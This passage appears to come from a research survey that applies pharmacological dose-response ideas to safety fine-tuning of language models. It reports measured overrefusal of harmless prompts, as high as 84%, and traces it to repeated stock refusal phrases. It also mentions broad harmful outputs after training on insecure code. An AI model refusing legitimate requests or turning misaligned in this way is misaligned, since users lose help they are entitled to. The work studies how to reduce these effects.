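where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, the strengths of the update along its separate directions, in descending order. A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 12/9, or 1.33, because one direction dominates. For full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

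To support their hypothesis that refusal needs only a few directions, they analyse a linear model of two tasks, reasoning and safety. In each task, only some directions of the input carry a signal, and the rest are noise. The loss for weights W is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

Here Θ contains the ideal weights for the task, and s and σ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. P keeps the part of a matrix that lies in the signal directions, and P⊥ keeps the remainder. The model rests on these assumptions:

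- The signal directions of the two tasks are perpendicular.
- Training starts from the ideal weights for reasoning.
- Both tasks have the same value of C = s²‖Θ‖², the loss when all weights are zero.
- The noise is weak, and learning any safety direction lowers the safety loss more than removing any reasoning direction.
- Training continues until the safety loss is as low as it can go.

Full fine-tuning then ends at the ideal weights for safety. The safety loss is zero, but the reasoning loss is at least C, as bad as having no reasoning weights. Fine-tuning removes the reasoning weights because they respond to noise in the safety task, so removing them slightly lowers the safety loss.

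The result depends heavily on the last assumption. With gradient descent at learning rate η, each step multiplies the error in the safety directions by 1 − 2ηs² and the reasoning weights by 1 − 2ησ². If s² = 1, σ² = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the factors are 0.8 and 0.9998. By our calculation, after 50 steps the model has learned the safety task almost perfectly and kept 99% of its reasoning weights. Losing half of them would take about 3,500 steps. In this model, stopping early protects reasoning about as well as a low rank does.

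LoRA can fail if its rank is too low. The safety loss is then at least

C · (1 − r / intdim(Θ_ft))

or zero if this is negative, where Θ_ft contains the ideal safety weights and intdim, the intrinsic dimension, has the same formula as stable rank. If safety had an intrinsic dimension of 4, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 75% of C. If refusal needed all the directions in the full update, with a stable rank of 40 or more, rank 1 would leave at least 97.5%. Since rank-1 adapters did make the models safe, most of those directions were probably unnecessary.

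A rank that is too high damages reasoning. Write r_ft for the exact rank of the ideal safety weights. When r is larger than r_ft, the adapter uses its spare directions to remove the strongest reasoning directions, again to reduce noise. Apart from small terms, the reasoning loss is at most

C · (r − r_ft) / intdim(Θ_base)

where Θ_base contains the ideal reasoning weights. With r_ft = 1 and r = 8, the adapter has seven spare directions. The bound is 7/118.5, or about 6% of C, if reasoning has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, but 7/15.5, or about 45%, if the dimension is 15.5.

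Xue and Mirzasoleiman plot both losses and mark the ranks at which both are small. Ranks below this therapeutic window add too little safety, and ranks above it damage reasoning too much. If a developer tolerates a reasoning loss of 10% of C, we calculate that the bound allows ranks 1 to 12 at an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, but only ranks 1 and 2 at 15.5.

The theory correctly predicts that reasoning declines as rank increases. It doesn't predict the drop in safety at rank 64, because in the theory, directions beyond those the safety task needs do not reduce safety.

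### Do the two tasks use separate directions?

The assumption of perpendicular tasks is doubtful for real models. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on harmless data with adapters of several ranks. The classifier's accuracy afterwards was more than 10% lower in every layer. They also prove that if ordinary prompts activate the weights responsible for safety, their gradient can't be perpendicular to those weights. A low rank alone therefore doesn't keep two abilities separate.

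Mou and colleagues report that LoRA updates overlap less than full fine-tuning updates with the main directions of the original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report less overlap for LoRA, but the difference was sometimes small.

If overlap causes the damage, removing it should help. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by replacing a trained update with

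λ (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where U and V contain the 64 strongest output and input directions of the original matrix and I is the identity matrix. This weakened safety, so they multiplied the result by a factor λ of up to 1.25. The trade-off between safety and reasoning improved on AIME and GPQA, improved slightly on MBPP+ and worsened slightly on HumanEval+. Overlap with the strongest directions therefore explains at most a small part of the remaining loss.

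### A failure on a small model

LoRA's advantage did not extend to every model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested, and the method failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The linear model can explain this failure if Qwen's abilities have a low intrinsic dimension, because each spare direction in the adapter then removes a larger share of those abilities.

Other differences could also be responsible. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is small and lacks reasoning training. Its size is the more plausible alternative explanation, because Mou and colleagues preserved most abilities of ordinary chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues' results with rank-16 adapters also suggest that size matters, since overrefusal rose far more on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model than on a 14-billion-parameter one.

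Varying the rank can help distinguish the explanations. In the linear model, an adapter with rank r_ft has no spare directions, so it does almost no damage even when the intrinsic dimension is low. If a small model still loses its abilities at the lowest rank that makes it safe, low intrinsic dimension can't be the full explanation. Running the same sweep on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model would test the effect of size without changing the kind of model.

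### Choosing modules and layers

A developer can also restrict an adapter to certain parts of the model. Each layer contains attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP's up projection expands the token's representation, and its down projection compresses it back to its original size.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no clear difference between adapting only the MLP and adapting the attention matrices as well. Within the MLP, adapting only the up projection gave the best trade-off and adapting only the down projection was noticeably worse, but they don't know why.

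Thinking Machines also found that, in general fine-tuning, adapting both the attention and MLP layers worked no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Adapting only the attention layers did worse, even with a similar number of trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion at rank 256, against 0.24 billion for the MLP layers at rank 128).

Xue and Mirzasoleiman put a rank-1 adapter on the up projection in 16 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 48 layers, comparing layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40. The adapter on the middle layers matched one on all layers on AIME and GPQA and was only slightly worse on the programming tests, while those on the early and late layers did noticeably worse. By our calculation, the middle adapter has about 300,000 trainable values, or 0.002% of the model's parameters. Dabas and colleagues also got their best results from a middle layer when they trained a model to refuse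 less.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* also puts LoRA adapters on only a few layers. Its method, SafeReAct, tries to restore safety behaviour that reasoning training has masked, and it made four reasoning models much safer without reducing their reasoning performance. According to a talk about the method, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, training requires only harmful prompts, with no written refusals, and overrefusal did not rise significantly. SafeReAct adjusts the model's internal activity directly, so ordinary refusal training on the same layers might still cause overrefusal.

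### Evidence from chat models

Mou and colleagues provide a better comparison of learning rates. They trained chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, using a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, in line with the tenfold rule. They also tried full fine-tuning on these prompts mixed with 12,000 general instructions. All figures in the table are percentages.

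| Model | Training | Unsafe rate, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixture | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixture | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
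| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 29.55 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.10 | 45.2 | 59.4 |
| | Full, mixture | 14.50 | 74.7 | 65.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 6.10 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

On both Qwen models, full fine-tuning on safety data made the model safer than LoRA did, so its larger losses could reflect a higher dose. On Llama, the unsafe rates are nearly equal, but both are so close to zero that even a large difference in dose would barely show. The runs on the mixture are more informative. On Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA had half the unsafe rate of the mixture and scored 8.8 points higher on MATH-500, almost three standard errors. A lower dose of the same treatment can't improve both safety and math scores, though the general instructions in the mixture may have hurt mathematics.

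Llama's MMLU score of 9.3% probably reflects refusals and badly formatted answers more than lost knowledge. If the model had merely forgotten the answers, it would still be expected to score about 25% by guessing. The software accepted an answer only if it began with the correct option, and Mou and colleagues saw the fully fine-tuned models refuse many harmless instructions.

LoRA also appears to have acted more selectively inside the models, since it changed internal activity less than full fine-tuning did on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreak prompts. Its effect on Llama's general abilities depended on the training data. LoRA adapters trained on 4,000 finance or programming examples reduced those abilities more than the safety adapter did.

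More safety data had a strong effect despite LoRA's restriction on rank. In another experiment, Mou and colleagues added the jailbreak types in three rounds. Llama's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its MATH-500 score stayed between 45.8% and 46.4%.

Mou and colleagues' rank sweep partly contradicts the one on reasoning models. Very large ranks weakened safety in both studies, but in Mou and colleagues' sweep very small ranks did slightly more damage to general abilities. Scaling could explain both of their findings, because a fixed α gives small adapters larger updates. The best rank for the 14-billion-parameter model was 16, so rank 1 is not always best.

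### Low rank and overrefusal

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with rank-128 LoRA for its own safety method. Using LoRA raised compliance with harmless requests from 95.2% to 97.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma 2 9B, while attack success and accuracy changed by at most about 0.6 percentage points. LoRA can therefore reduce overrefusal even at a fairly high rank.

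Low rank did not prevent overrefusal in *C-ΔΘ* (2026). Its comparison method trained rank-32 adapters on about 700 harmful requests paired with refusals, with no helpful answers. Across six models and five categories of harm, the models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. DirectRefusal contains no helpful answers either, so it is a serious gap that Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for overrefusal. Their models could still solve mathematics problems, but might still have refused many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

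An experiment outside safety training shows that a low adapter rank can broaden the side effects of fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The share of such answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In separate runs, full fine-tuning produced 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter can't learn the narrow task separately, so it strengthens a general tendency the model already has.

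The trend did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the sweep included only one run per rank. Drake and Eberstadt then repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. At the lowest rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. Every rank-64 adapter fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt therefore interpret the trend as a joint effect of rank and learning rate.

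Chat models also already have a general tendency to refuse. A rank-1 adapter might lower the unsafe rate by strengthening that tendency for every request that sounds dangerous, whereas a larger adapter has room to learn exceptions. To test whether those exceptions need a higher rank than refusal itself, one could add look-alikes with helpful answers to DirectRefusal and repeat the rank sweep, tuning the learning rate at each rank.

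## The therapeutic index and the therapeutic window

Data, learning rate and adapter rank each affect refusals, overrefusal and capability, so a developer choosing a setting has to weigh the benefit against the side effects. The therapeutic index and the therapeutic window are two ways to do this.

### A ratio of two doses

Saganuwan (2020), in *Comparative therapeutic index, lethal time and safety margin*, gives the established formulas:

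therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

margin of safety = TD1 / ED99

ED50 is again the half-effect dose for the wanted effect. TD50 is the dose at which a stated unwanted effect reaches 50%, such as the number of safety examples at which the model refuses half of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The margin of safety, a stricter measure, is the dose at which the unwanted effect reaches 1% divided by the dose that gives 99% of the wanted effect. If it is above 1, some dose gives almost all of the benefit with almost none of the harm.

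The index depends on the unwanted effect used to calculate it. Vuckovic, Prostran and colleagues (2011), in *Pharmacological Evaluation of 3-Carbomethoxy Fentanyl in Mice*, found that 0.025 milligrams of fentanyl per kilogram relieved pain in half of the mice. At 0.073 milligrams, half could no longer stay on a rotating rod for a minute, and 26.3 milligrams killed half within a day. Fentanyl's index was therefore 2.9 for loss of coordination and about 1,062 for death.

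The same thing happens with the reasoning model that Xie and colleagues trained on DirectRefusal. Its ED50 was probably below ten examples, and we estimated that halving the mathematics score took at least 140, which puts the index for mathematics above 14. But overrefusal stayed close to 50% from ten examples to 1,000, so the index for overrefusal could be barely above 1 or more than 100.

### Why a ratio of medians can mislead

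Few developers would be satisfied with halving the unsafe rate, and few would accept a model that refuses half of all look-alikes. The index describes the middle of both curves, while the decision depends on their ends. If both effects follow Emax curves that run from 0 to 100%, with Hill coefficients h_E for the wanted effect and h_T for the unwanted one, the general formula for effective doses gives

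ED99 = ED50 · 99^(1/h_E)

TD1 = TD50 / 99^(1/h_T)

and dividing the second by the first gives

TD1 / ED99 = index / 99^(1/h_E + 1/h_T)

The table shows our calculations for an index of 100, with the same Hill coefficient for both curves.

| Hill coefficient | TD10/ED90 | TD1/ED99 | Unwanted effect at ED99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 2 | 11 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 33 | 10 | 0.0001% |

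A treatment with an index of 100 causes half of the maximum harm at the dose that gives nearly all of the benefit if its curves are shallow, but practically no harm at that dose if they are steep. The index is therefore little help in judging whether a usable dose exists unless the slopes of both curves are also known.

Experiments rarely measure TD1 and ED99. One percent of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts is two or three prompts, and a model that refused 2% of them before training has no TD1. Ratios at less extreme levels are easier to estimate. Ritz and colleagues suggest levels such as 10% and 90% for describing the gap between safe and harmful doses. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* keeps the half-effect dose for the benefit but uses the dose that causes 10% of the maximum harm. If even the ordinary index is close to 1, changing the dose can't separate benefit from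 harm, and the treatment itself has to change.

### The window as a set of doses

The therapeutic window avoids ratios. The developer decides on the highest acceptable unsafe rate, u, and the highest acceptable overrefusal rate, o. The window is then

{D : unsafe rate at D ≤ u and overrefusal rate at D ≤ o}

In drug terms, u sets the minimum efficacy and o the maximum toxicity. A limit on the safety tax can serve as a third condition. Identifying which tested doses qualify doesn't require fitting a curve, and the definition still works when a curve changes direction.

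The window may then consist of separate pieces. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses the term for the range of steering strengths between those with too weak an effect and those that make the model's output collapse. For one trait, eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse while higher ones led to a new, stable kind of behaviour, so a ratio of two doses can't describe the curve.

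### Three answer styles at four doses

*Refuse without Refusal* has an unusually useful dose table because it reports both harmful answers and overrefusal at every dose. Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim took harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a language model rewrite the answers in three styles. "Statement only" answers are a short apology and refusal. "Rationale only" answers give reasons why the act is illegal or dangerous, without stating a refusal. The third style puts the statement before the rationale.

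They trained four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. Every run used rank-64 adapters, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 and ten epochs. By our calculation, adding more safety examples raised their share of the data from 20% to 67% and lengthened the runs from 200 to 480 steps. "Dose" here therefore means the number of safety examples, their share of the data and the length of the run together.

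Each cell in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate on MaliciousInstruct, a list of 100 harmful requests, followed by its overrefusal rate on XSTest. On AdvBench, the unsafe rate was 3% or lower in every run.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2% / 52% | 6% / 29% | 2% / 61% |
| 512 | 0% / 68% | 4% / 25% | 1% / 63% |
| 1,024 | 0% / 76% | 1% / 29% | 2% / 64% |
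| 2,048 | 0% / 84% | 0% / 30% | 1% / 65% |

These overrefusal rates come from a strict judge, which also counts evasive answers and answers with excessive warnings as refusals. For the model trained on 256 rationales, the overrefusal rate was 29% according to this judge and 26% according to human reviewers. The more lenient judge that Kim and Kim used for harmful requests would have given a rate of 19%.

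For the statement-only style, we can estimate TD50. We assume that the model would refuse no harmless prompts without safety data and all of them at a very large dose. The overrefusal rate y then follows

log(y / (1 − y)) = h · (log D − log TD50)

A binomial maximum likelihood fit gives h = 0.75 and a TD50 of about 214 examples. The 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 150 to 290. If overrefusal levelled off at 90% instead of 100%, TD50 would be about 235. The same fitting method gives a TD50 of about 150 on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

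We can't calculate the ED50 from the table because it has no model trained without safety data, and the smallest dose had already brought the unsafe rate down to 2 or 3%. To see what the index might be, we assume a starting unsafe rate of 30% or 60%, a floor of zero and a rate of 3% at 256 examples.

| Assumed starting rate | Assumed h | ED50 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 60% | 2 | 59 | 3.6 |
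| 30% | 1 | 28 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 2 | 85 | 2.5 |

The data don't favour any of these rows, so the index has no point estimate. Even in the best row, with an index of 16, it would take 148 examples under the assumed curve to bring the unsafe rate down to 5%, and by then the model would refuse 43% of the harmless prompts. The fitted TD1 is about half an example.

The window is easier to read from the table. Suppose a dose qualifies if the unsafe rate is at most 5% on both harmful tests and the overrefusal rate is at most 50% on XSTest. With statements only, no tested dose qualifies, although 256 examples come within sampling error of the overrefusal limit and a slightly smaller dose might pass. With statement and rationale together, no tested dose qualifies either. With rationales only, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples all qualify, and overrefusal never gets near 50%, so there is no TD50 to report.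 If the overrefusal limit is 20%, no dose in the table qualifies.

### Style against amount

The other three base models show a similar pattern. The table gives XSTest overrefusal at 256 examples and at 2,048.

| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 84% | 29% → 30% | 61% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44% → 59% | 25% → 32% | 51% → 57% |
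| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 60% | 32% → 40% | 56% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 80% | 35% → 46% | 63% → 66% |

By our calculation, using eight times as many examples raised overrefusal by an average of 17 percentage points with statements only, 7 with rationales only and 4 with both. Switching from statements to rationales at the same dose lowered overrefusal by an average of 30 points across all models and doses. Within the tested range, the style of the answers changed the window more than the amount of data did.

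That comparison leaves out the range between zero and 256 examples, where overrefusal may have risen fastest. Overrefusal also still grows with rationales on at least one model, Qwen, where it rises from 35% to 46%, or about 2.5 standard errors. A straight-line extrapolation of the log-odds would reach 50% at around 3,400 examples.

At small doses, training with rationales left the models somewhat less safe than training with statements only. With 512 examples, Mistral answered 12% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and Gemma 11%, compared with 2% and 0% for statements only. At 2,048 examples, both were down to 4%. Mistral meets a 5% limit only at the largest dose, so rationales may need a larger dose to work as well. Gemma meets it at 256 and 2,048 examples but not in between, though with 100 prompts per test, that gap could easily be noise.

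Kim and Kim found no consistent loss of safety on four jailbreak tests, and Llama's average capability scores differed by less than one point between styles. Both comparisons used 256 examples. Without a score from before safety training, the comparisons can't measure the safety tax.

### What the refusal statement does

According to *Refuse without Refusal*, training on stock refusals teaches a model to react to surface cues, such as the word "kill", instead of the meaning of a request. Kim and Kim tested this by altering the answers in the 256-example set. The table shows the results for Llama.

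| Answers in the safety data | XSTest overrefusal |
|---|---|
| Rationale that names the requested act | 20% |
| First sentence of the rationale | 26% |
| Full rationale | 29% |
| Rationale in generic wording | 34% |
| Rationale, then refusal | 40% |
| Rationale after one of 15 different refusals | 45% |
| Rationale after "Thank you for asking!" | 56% |
| Rationale after a stock refusal | 61% |

A polite phrase that contained no refusal nearly doubled overrefusal. One likely reason is that it opened every safety answer and none of the ordinary ones. The model would then only need to detect whether a prompt resembles safety data, and once it has written the opening, a lecture follows. Varying the refusals removed half of the 32-point gap between a stock refusal and a bare rationale. Because the requests and rationales stayed the same, this is better evidence than the earlier dataset comparisons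 that repetition causes overrefusal.

Answer length does not explain the gap. The one-sentence rationales averaged 98 characters and the refusal statements 89, yet the rationales led to 26% overrefusal and the statements to 52%.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", refusals of harmless prompts containing it rose from 12% to 28%, but they stayed at 10 to 12% when a different word was chosen. Refusals of harmless money questions rose from 40% to 64% when the chosen word was "money", and to 58% when it was a different word. There seems to be a general effect as well as a word-specific one, though each word had only 50 test prompts.

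### An interval for the index

An index needs an interval as much as any other estimate. Because it is a positive ratio, its uncertainty is usually lopsided, and the logarithm is easier to work with:

log(index) = log(TD50) − log(ED50)

The interval for fentanyl's index of 2.9 ran from 1.6 to 5.4, which is a factor of about 1.8 in each direction. Ritz and colleagues describe several formulas for such intervals and mention the bootstrap as a useful addition to their software. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For safety fine-tuning, we would do it as follows:

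1. Draw a new set of harmful prompts and a new set of harmless ones from the originals, with replacement, and use the same draw at every dose.
2. If there are several training runs per dose, draw among those as well, and keep each run's two outcomes together.
3. Refit both curves and record log(TD50) − log(ED50).
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and convert them back from logarithms.

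Keeping the outcomes of a run together matters because a run that happens to move the model further will probably both lower the unsafe rate and raise overrefusal. The two estimated doses then shift in the same direction, and part of the error cancels in their ratio.

Suppose a new experiment estimated TD50 at 214 and ED50 at 30, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.25 on the log scale. The therapeutic index would be 214/30 = 7.1. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the log index would be √(0.16² + 0.25²) = 0.30, which gives a 95% interval for the index from about 4 to 13.

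Some resamples will give no finite ED50, or an ED50 of zero. Dropping them would make the interval too narrow, so an ED50 of zero should count as an infinite index. This problem would dominate in Kim and Kim's data. The bootstrap can describe the uncertainty in TD50, but resampling can't make up for the missing doses below 256.

### How sure to be that a dose is in the window

Measured rates are uncertain too, so a dose can appear to lie inside the window by luck. A method from cancer trials called EffTox handles this directly. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, explain that a dose D is admissible if

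Pr(efficacy at D > floor | data) > p_E

Pr(toxicity at D < ceiling | data) > p_T

Their leukaemia trial set the floor at a 45% response rate and the ceiling at 40% toxicity. A dose needed only a 3% probability of meeting the floor and a 5% probability of meeting the ceiling, so the trial would abandon it only if it almost certainly failed one of them. If no dose remained admissible, the trial would stop.

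We applied the same rule to the Llama models trained on rationales, with limits of 5% for harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct and 30% for overrefusal on XSTest. The calculation starts from a flat prior, under which all rates are equally likely before any data, and accounts only for uncertainty from sampling prompts.

| Safety examples | Probability that the unsafe rate is below 5% | Probability that overrefusal is below 30% |
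|---|---|---|
| 256 | 24% | 62% |
| 512 | 57% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 96% | 62% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 48% |

All four doses remain candidates under the trial's lenient thresholds, but none would if a developer required 95% certainty on both limits. Lenient thresholds make sense while researchers are still looking for promising doses, and strict ones make sense before release. Testing more prompts would remove much of the uncertainty here without any new training, but it would not remove the variation between training runs.

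### When several settings vary together

With three settings, the window becomes a region containing every combination (n, η, r) of number of examples n, learning rate η and rank r that meets the limits. A sweep over one setting, with the other two fixed, covers only a line through this region.

A window given only as a number of examples can mislead, because it may depend on the learning rate. Suppose that only the product of the number of examples and the learning rate, n × η, mattered, and that the acceptable range was 0.001 to 0.004. The window would be 100 to 400 examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, but 1,000 to 4,000 at 0.000001. Two laboratories using these rates could each report a correct window, and the windows would not overlap. Combining them into one range would be worse, because 4,000 examples at the higher rate is ten times the upper limit of 400.

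Real regions are unlikely to be that regular. Joshi and colleagues found that forgetting followed the peak learning rate more closely than total exposure, which would exclude high rates from the region however few examples a developer used. Rank also has a window in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, and its position depends on which abilities the developer wants to protect.

Li and colleagues' mixtures of safety examples and look-alikes give a real example of a two-dimensional window. If we set limits of 1.2% for the unsafe rate and 2% for overrefusal, four of their 15 mixtures qualify, those with 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples and 1,200 or 1,400 look-alikes. With safety data alone, overrefusal never fell below 11%, so a sweep without look-alikes would have suggested that the limits were unattainable. The window's exact edge is uncertain, since 0.1 percentage points of the unsafe rate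 is only two answers, and the window may extend beyond the largest amounts tested.

### Pareto fronts

A developer who does not want to fix limits in advance can use the Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other tested setting does better on one outcome without doing worse on another. The developer can rule out every setting that is not on the front, but still has to decide which trade-off to accept among those that remain.

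Among the 12 Llama models in Kim and Kim's table, those trained on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 rationales form the front on MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. Every model trained with refusal statements is worse than one of these on at least one outcome and better on neither. If AdvBench replaces MaliciousInstruct, only the 512-rationale model of these three stays on the front. Two models trained on both refusal statements and rationales join it because they gave one or two percentage points fewer harmful answers. But they also refused nearly 40 points more of the harmless prompts, so a setting on the front isn't necessarily a sensible choice.

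Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, plotted a Pareto front for 21 open models on OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, with 0.8% and 0.16%. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused even fewer harmless prompts, 0.26%, but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03).

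These models differ in their data and training methods as well as in how much safety training they had, so comparing them does not rule out a trade-off. Within a single setup, the trade-off is often clear. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a strong negative relation between safety and helpfulness across training configurations (R² = 0.77) and no clear improvement on both. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which examines optimizing safety instructions, reports that every checkpoint with a lower attack success rate refused slightly more harmless prompts. In the best case, attack success fell from 13.8% to 9.1% and overrefusal rose from 19.6% to 20.9%.

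Changing the dose mostly moves a model along a front. Better data can move the front itself, as rationales did for Llama.

### Weighted scores

To choose a single setting, a developer can combine the outcomes into one number. *A Bayesian quasi-likelihood design for identifying the minimum effective dose* gives a simple utility for drug trials, efficacy minus w times toxicity. For safety fine-tuning, the equivalent is to minimize

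cost = unsafe rate + w · overrefusal rate

Using MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, the three Llama models on the front have these costs, in percentage points:

- 512 rationales: 4 + 25w
- 1,024 rationales: 1 + 29w
- 2,048 rationales: 0 + 30w

The model with 2,048 examples has the best weighted score when w is below 0.8, and the model with 512 does when w is above 0.8. The model with 1,024 never has the best score, although it is on the Pareto front. A weighted sum can only select points where the front bulges towards the ideal, and this point lies just behind the straight line between its neighbours. The differences between these models are far too small to take seriously, but a weighted sum can also miss a point on the front when the data are precise. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for treating safety and helpfulness as separate objectives and looking for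 Pareto-efficient trade-offs instead of combining them ad hoc.

The weight should come from how people will use the model. If a share q of requests is harmful and a share s consists of harmless look-alikes, then

w = (s × cost of a wrong refusal) / (q × cost of a harmful answer)

Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful and 2% are look-alikes. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, w is 0.2 and the largest of the three doses is best. If it is ten times as bad, w is 2 and the smallest dose is best, even though the training results are the same.

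People may also find it hard to state their preferences consistently. EffTox ranks admissible doses using contours that join combinations of efficacy and toxicity it treats as equally desirable. It builds these contours from three reference points. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, asked clinicians to compare points on a contour built from reference points the clinicians had supplied. The clinicians strongly preferred some points to others, so the contour did not represent their judgment.

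Hall and colleagues also criticize scores that ignore attitudes to risk. A weighted sum gives the same score to a recipe that always produces an unsafe rate of 2% and one that produces 0% or 4% with equal probability. A developer who trains once and can do little testing might prefer the predictable recipe, while one who can train five models and release the best might prefer the variable one.

Their solution is a single utility function that treats gains and losses differently around a reference point and needs no separate limits. Limits and weights can also be combined. The quasi-likelihood design adds a penalty once toxicity exceeds a threshold, and an infinite penalty makes that threshold a hard limit. For safety fine-tuning, we would set the limits first and use a weighted score only to choose among the settings that meet them, because a developer can explain and check a maximum unsafe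 rate more easily than a weight.

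## Why estimates differ between studies and models

A limit such as "at most 5% unsafe answers" applies to one list of prompts, one judge and one trained model. If any of these changes, a dose that met the limit may no longer meet it, and the ED50 and TD50 estimates can change too.

### Tests that disagree

Li and colleagues measured overrefusal on five sets of harmless prompts. XSTest and OKTest are handwritten, PHTest is generated by software, and EvoRefuse and FalseReject come from searches for especially difficult prompts. The table shows how often the Llama model refused prompts from each set after training on three of the datasets.

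| Training data | XSTest | OKTest | PHTest | EvoRefuse | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 33.0% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 59.2% | 15.7% | 65.5% | 68.7% | 36.7% |
| Mixed dataset, 2,400 | 34.8% | 13.7% | 27.7% | 51.9% | 10.5% |

The model trained on WildJailbreak has the lowest overrefusal of the three on XSTest and the highest on FalseReject. The mixed dataset gives the lowest overrefusal on FalseReject, perhaps because Li and colleagues based their method of writing look-alikes on the one used to create FalseReject. Over all five tests, overrefusal averages 27.7% with the mixed dataset and 28.5% with WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, we calculate averages of 32.0% for the mixed dataset and 23.5% for WildJailbreak, which reverses the ranking. On Qwen, the mixed dataset has the lower average with or without FalseReject.

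TD50 therefore depends on the test as well as the model. With TRIDENT-Edge, Llama refused 56% of XSTest prompts after 2,400 examples, so its TD50 on that test is probably below 2,400. It refused only 19% of OKTest prompts after 2,400 examples and 16% after 19,000, so it has no TD50 on OKTest in the tested range. A fixed conversion between the two tests would not work, because OKTest gave the lower TD50 in Kim and Kim's experiment with refusal statements.

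### Judges and broken answers

Some of the gap between tests may come from the judging. Li and colleagues used one language model to judge all five sets, but followed each test's own rules. When they searched for training settings, they used a list of refusal phrases that includes "I must" and "I do not", which can also begin a helpful answer.

A judge's errors do not always distort the whole curve. Suppose it flags a share a of the safe answers as harmful and misses a share b of the harmful ones. The measured unsafe rate is then

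measured rate = a + (1 − a − b) · true rate

If a and b are the same at every dose, judge error shifts and compresses the Emax curve, which changes the baseline and floor but not ED50 or the Hill coefficient. With a = 3% and b = 10%, a true rate of 1% appears as 3.9%, so judge error can still affect whether a model meets a fixed limit.

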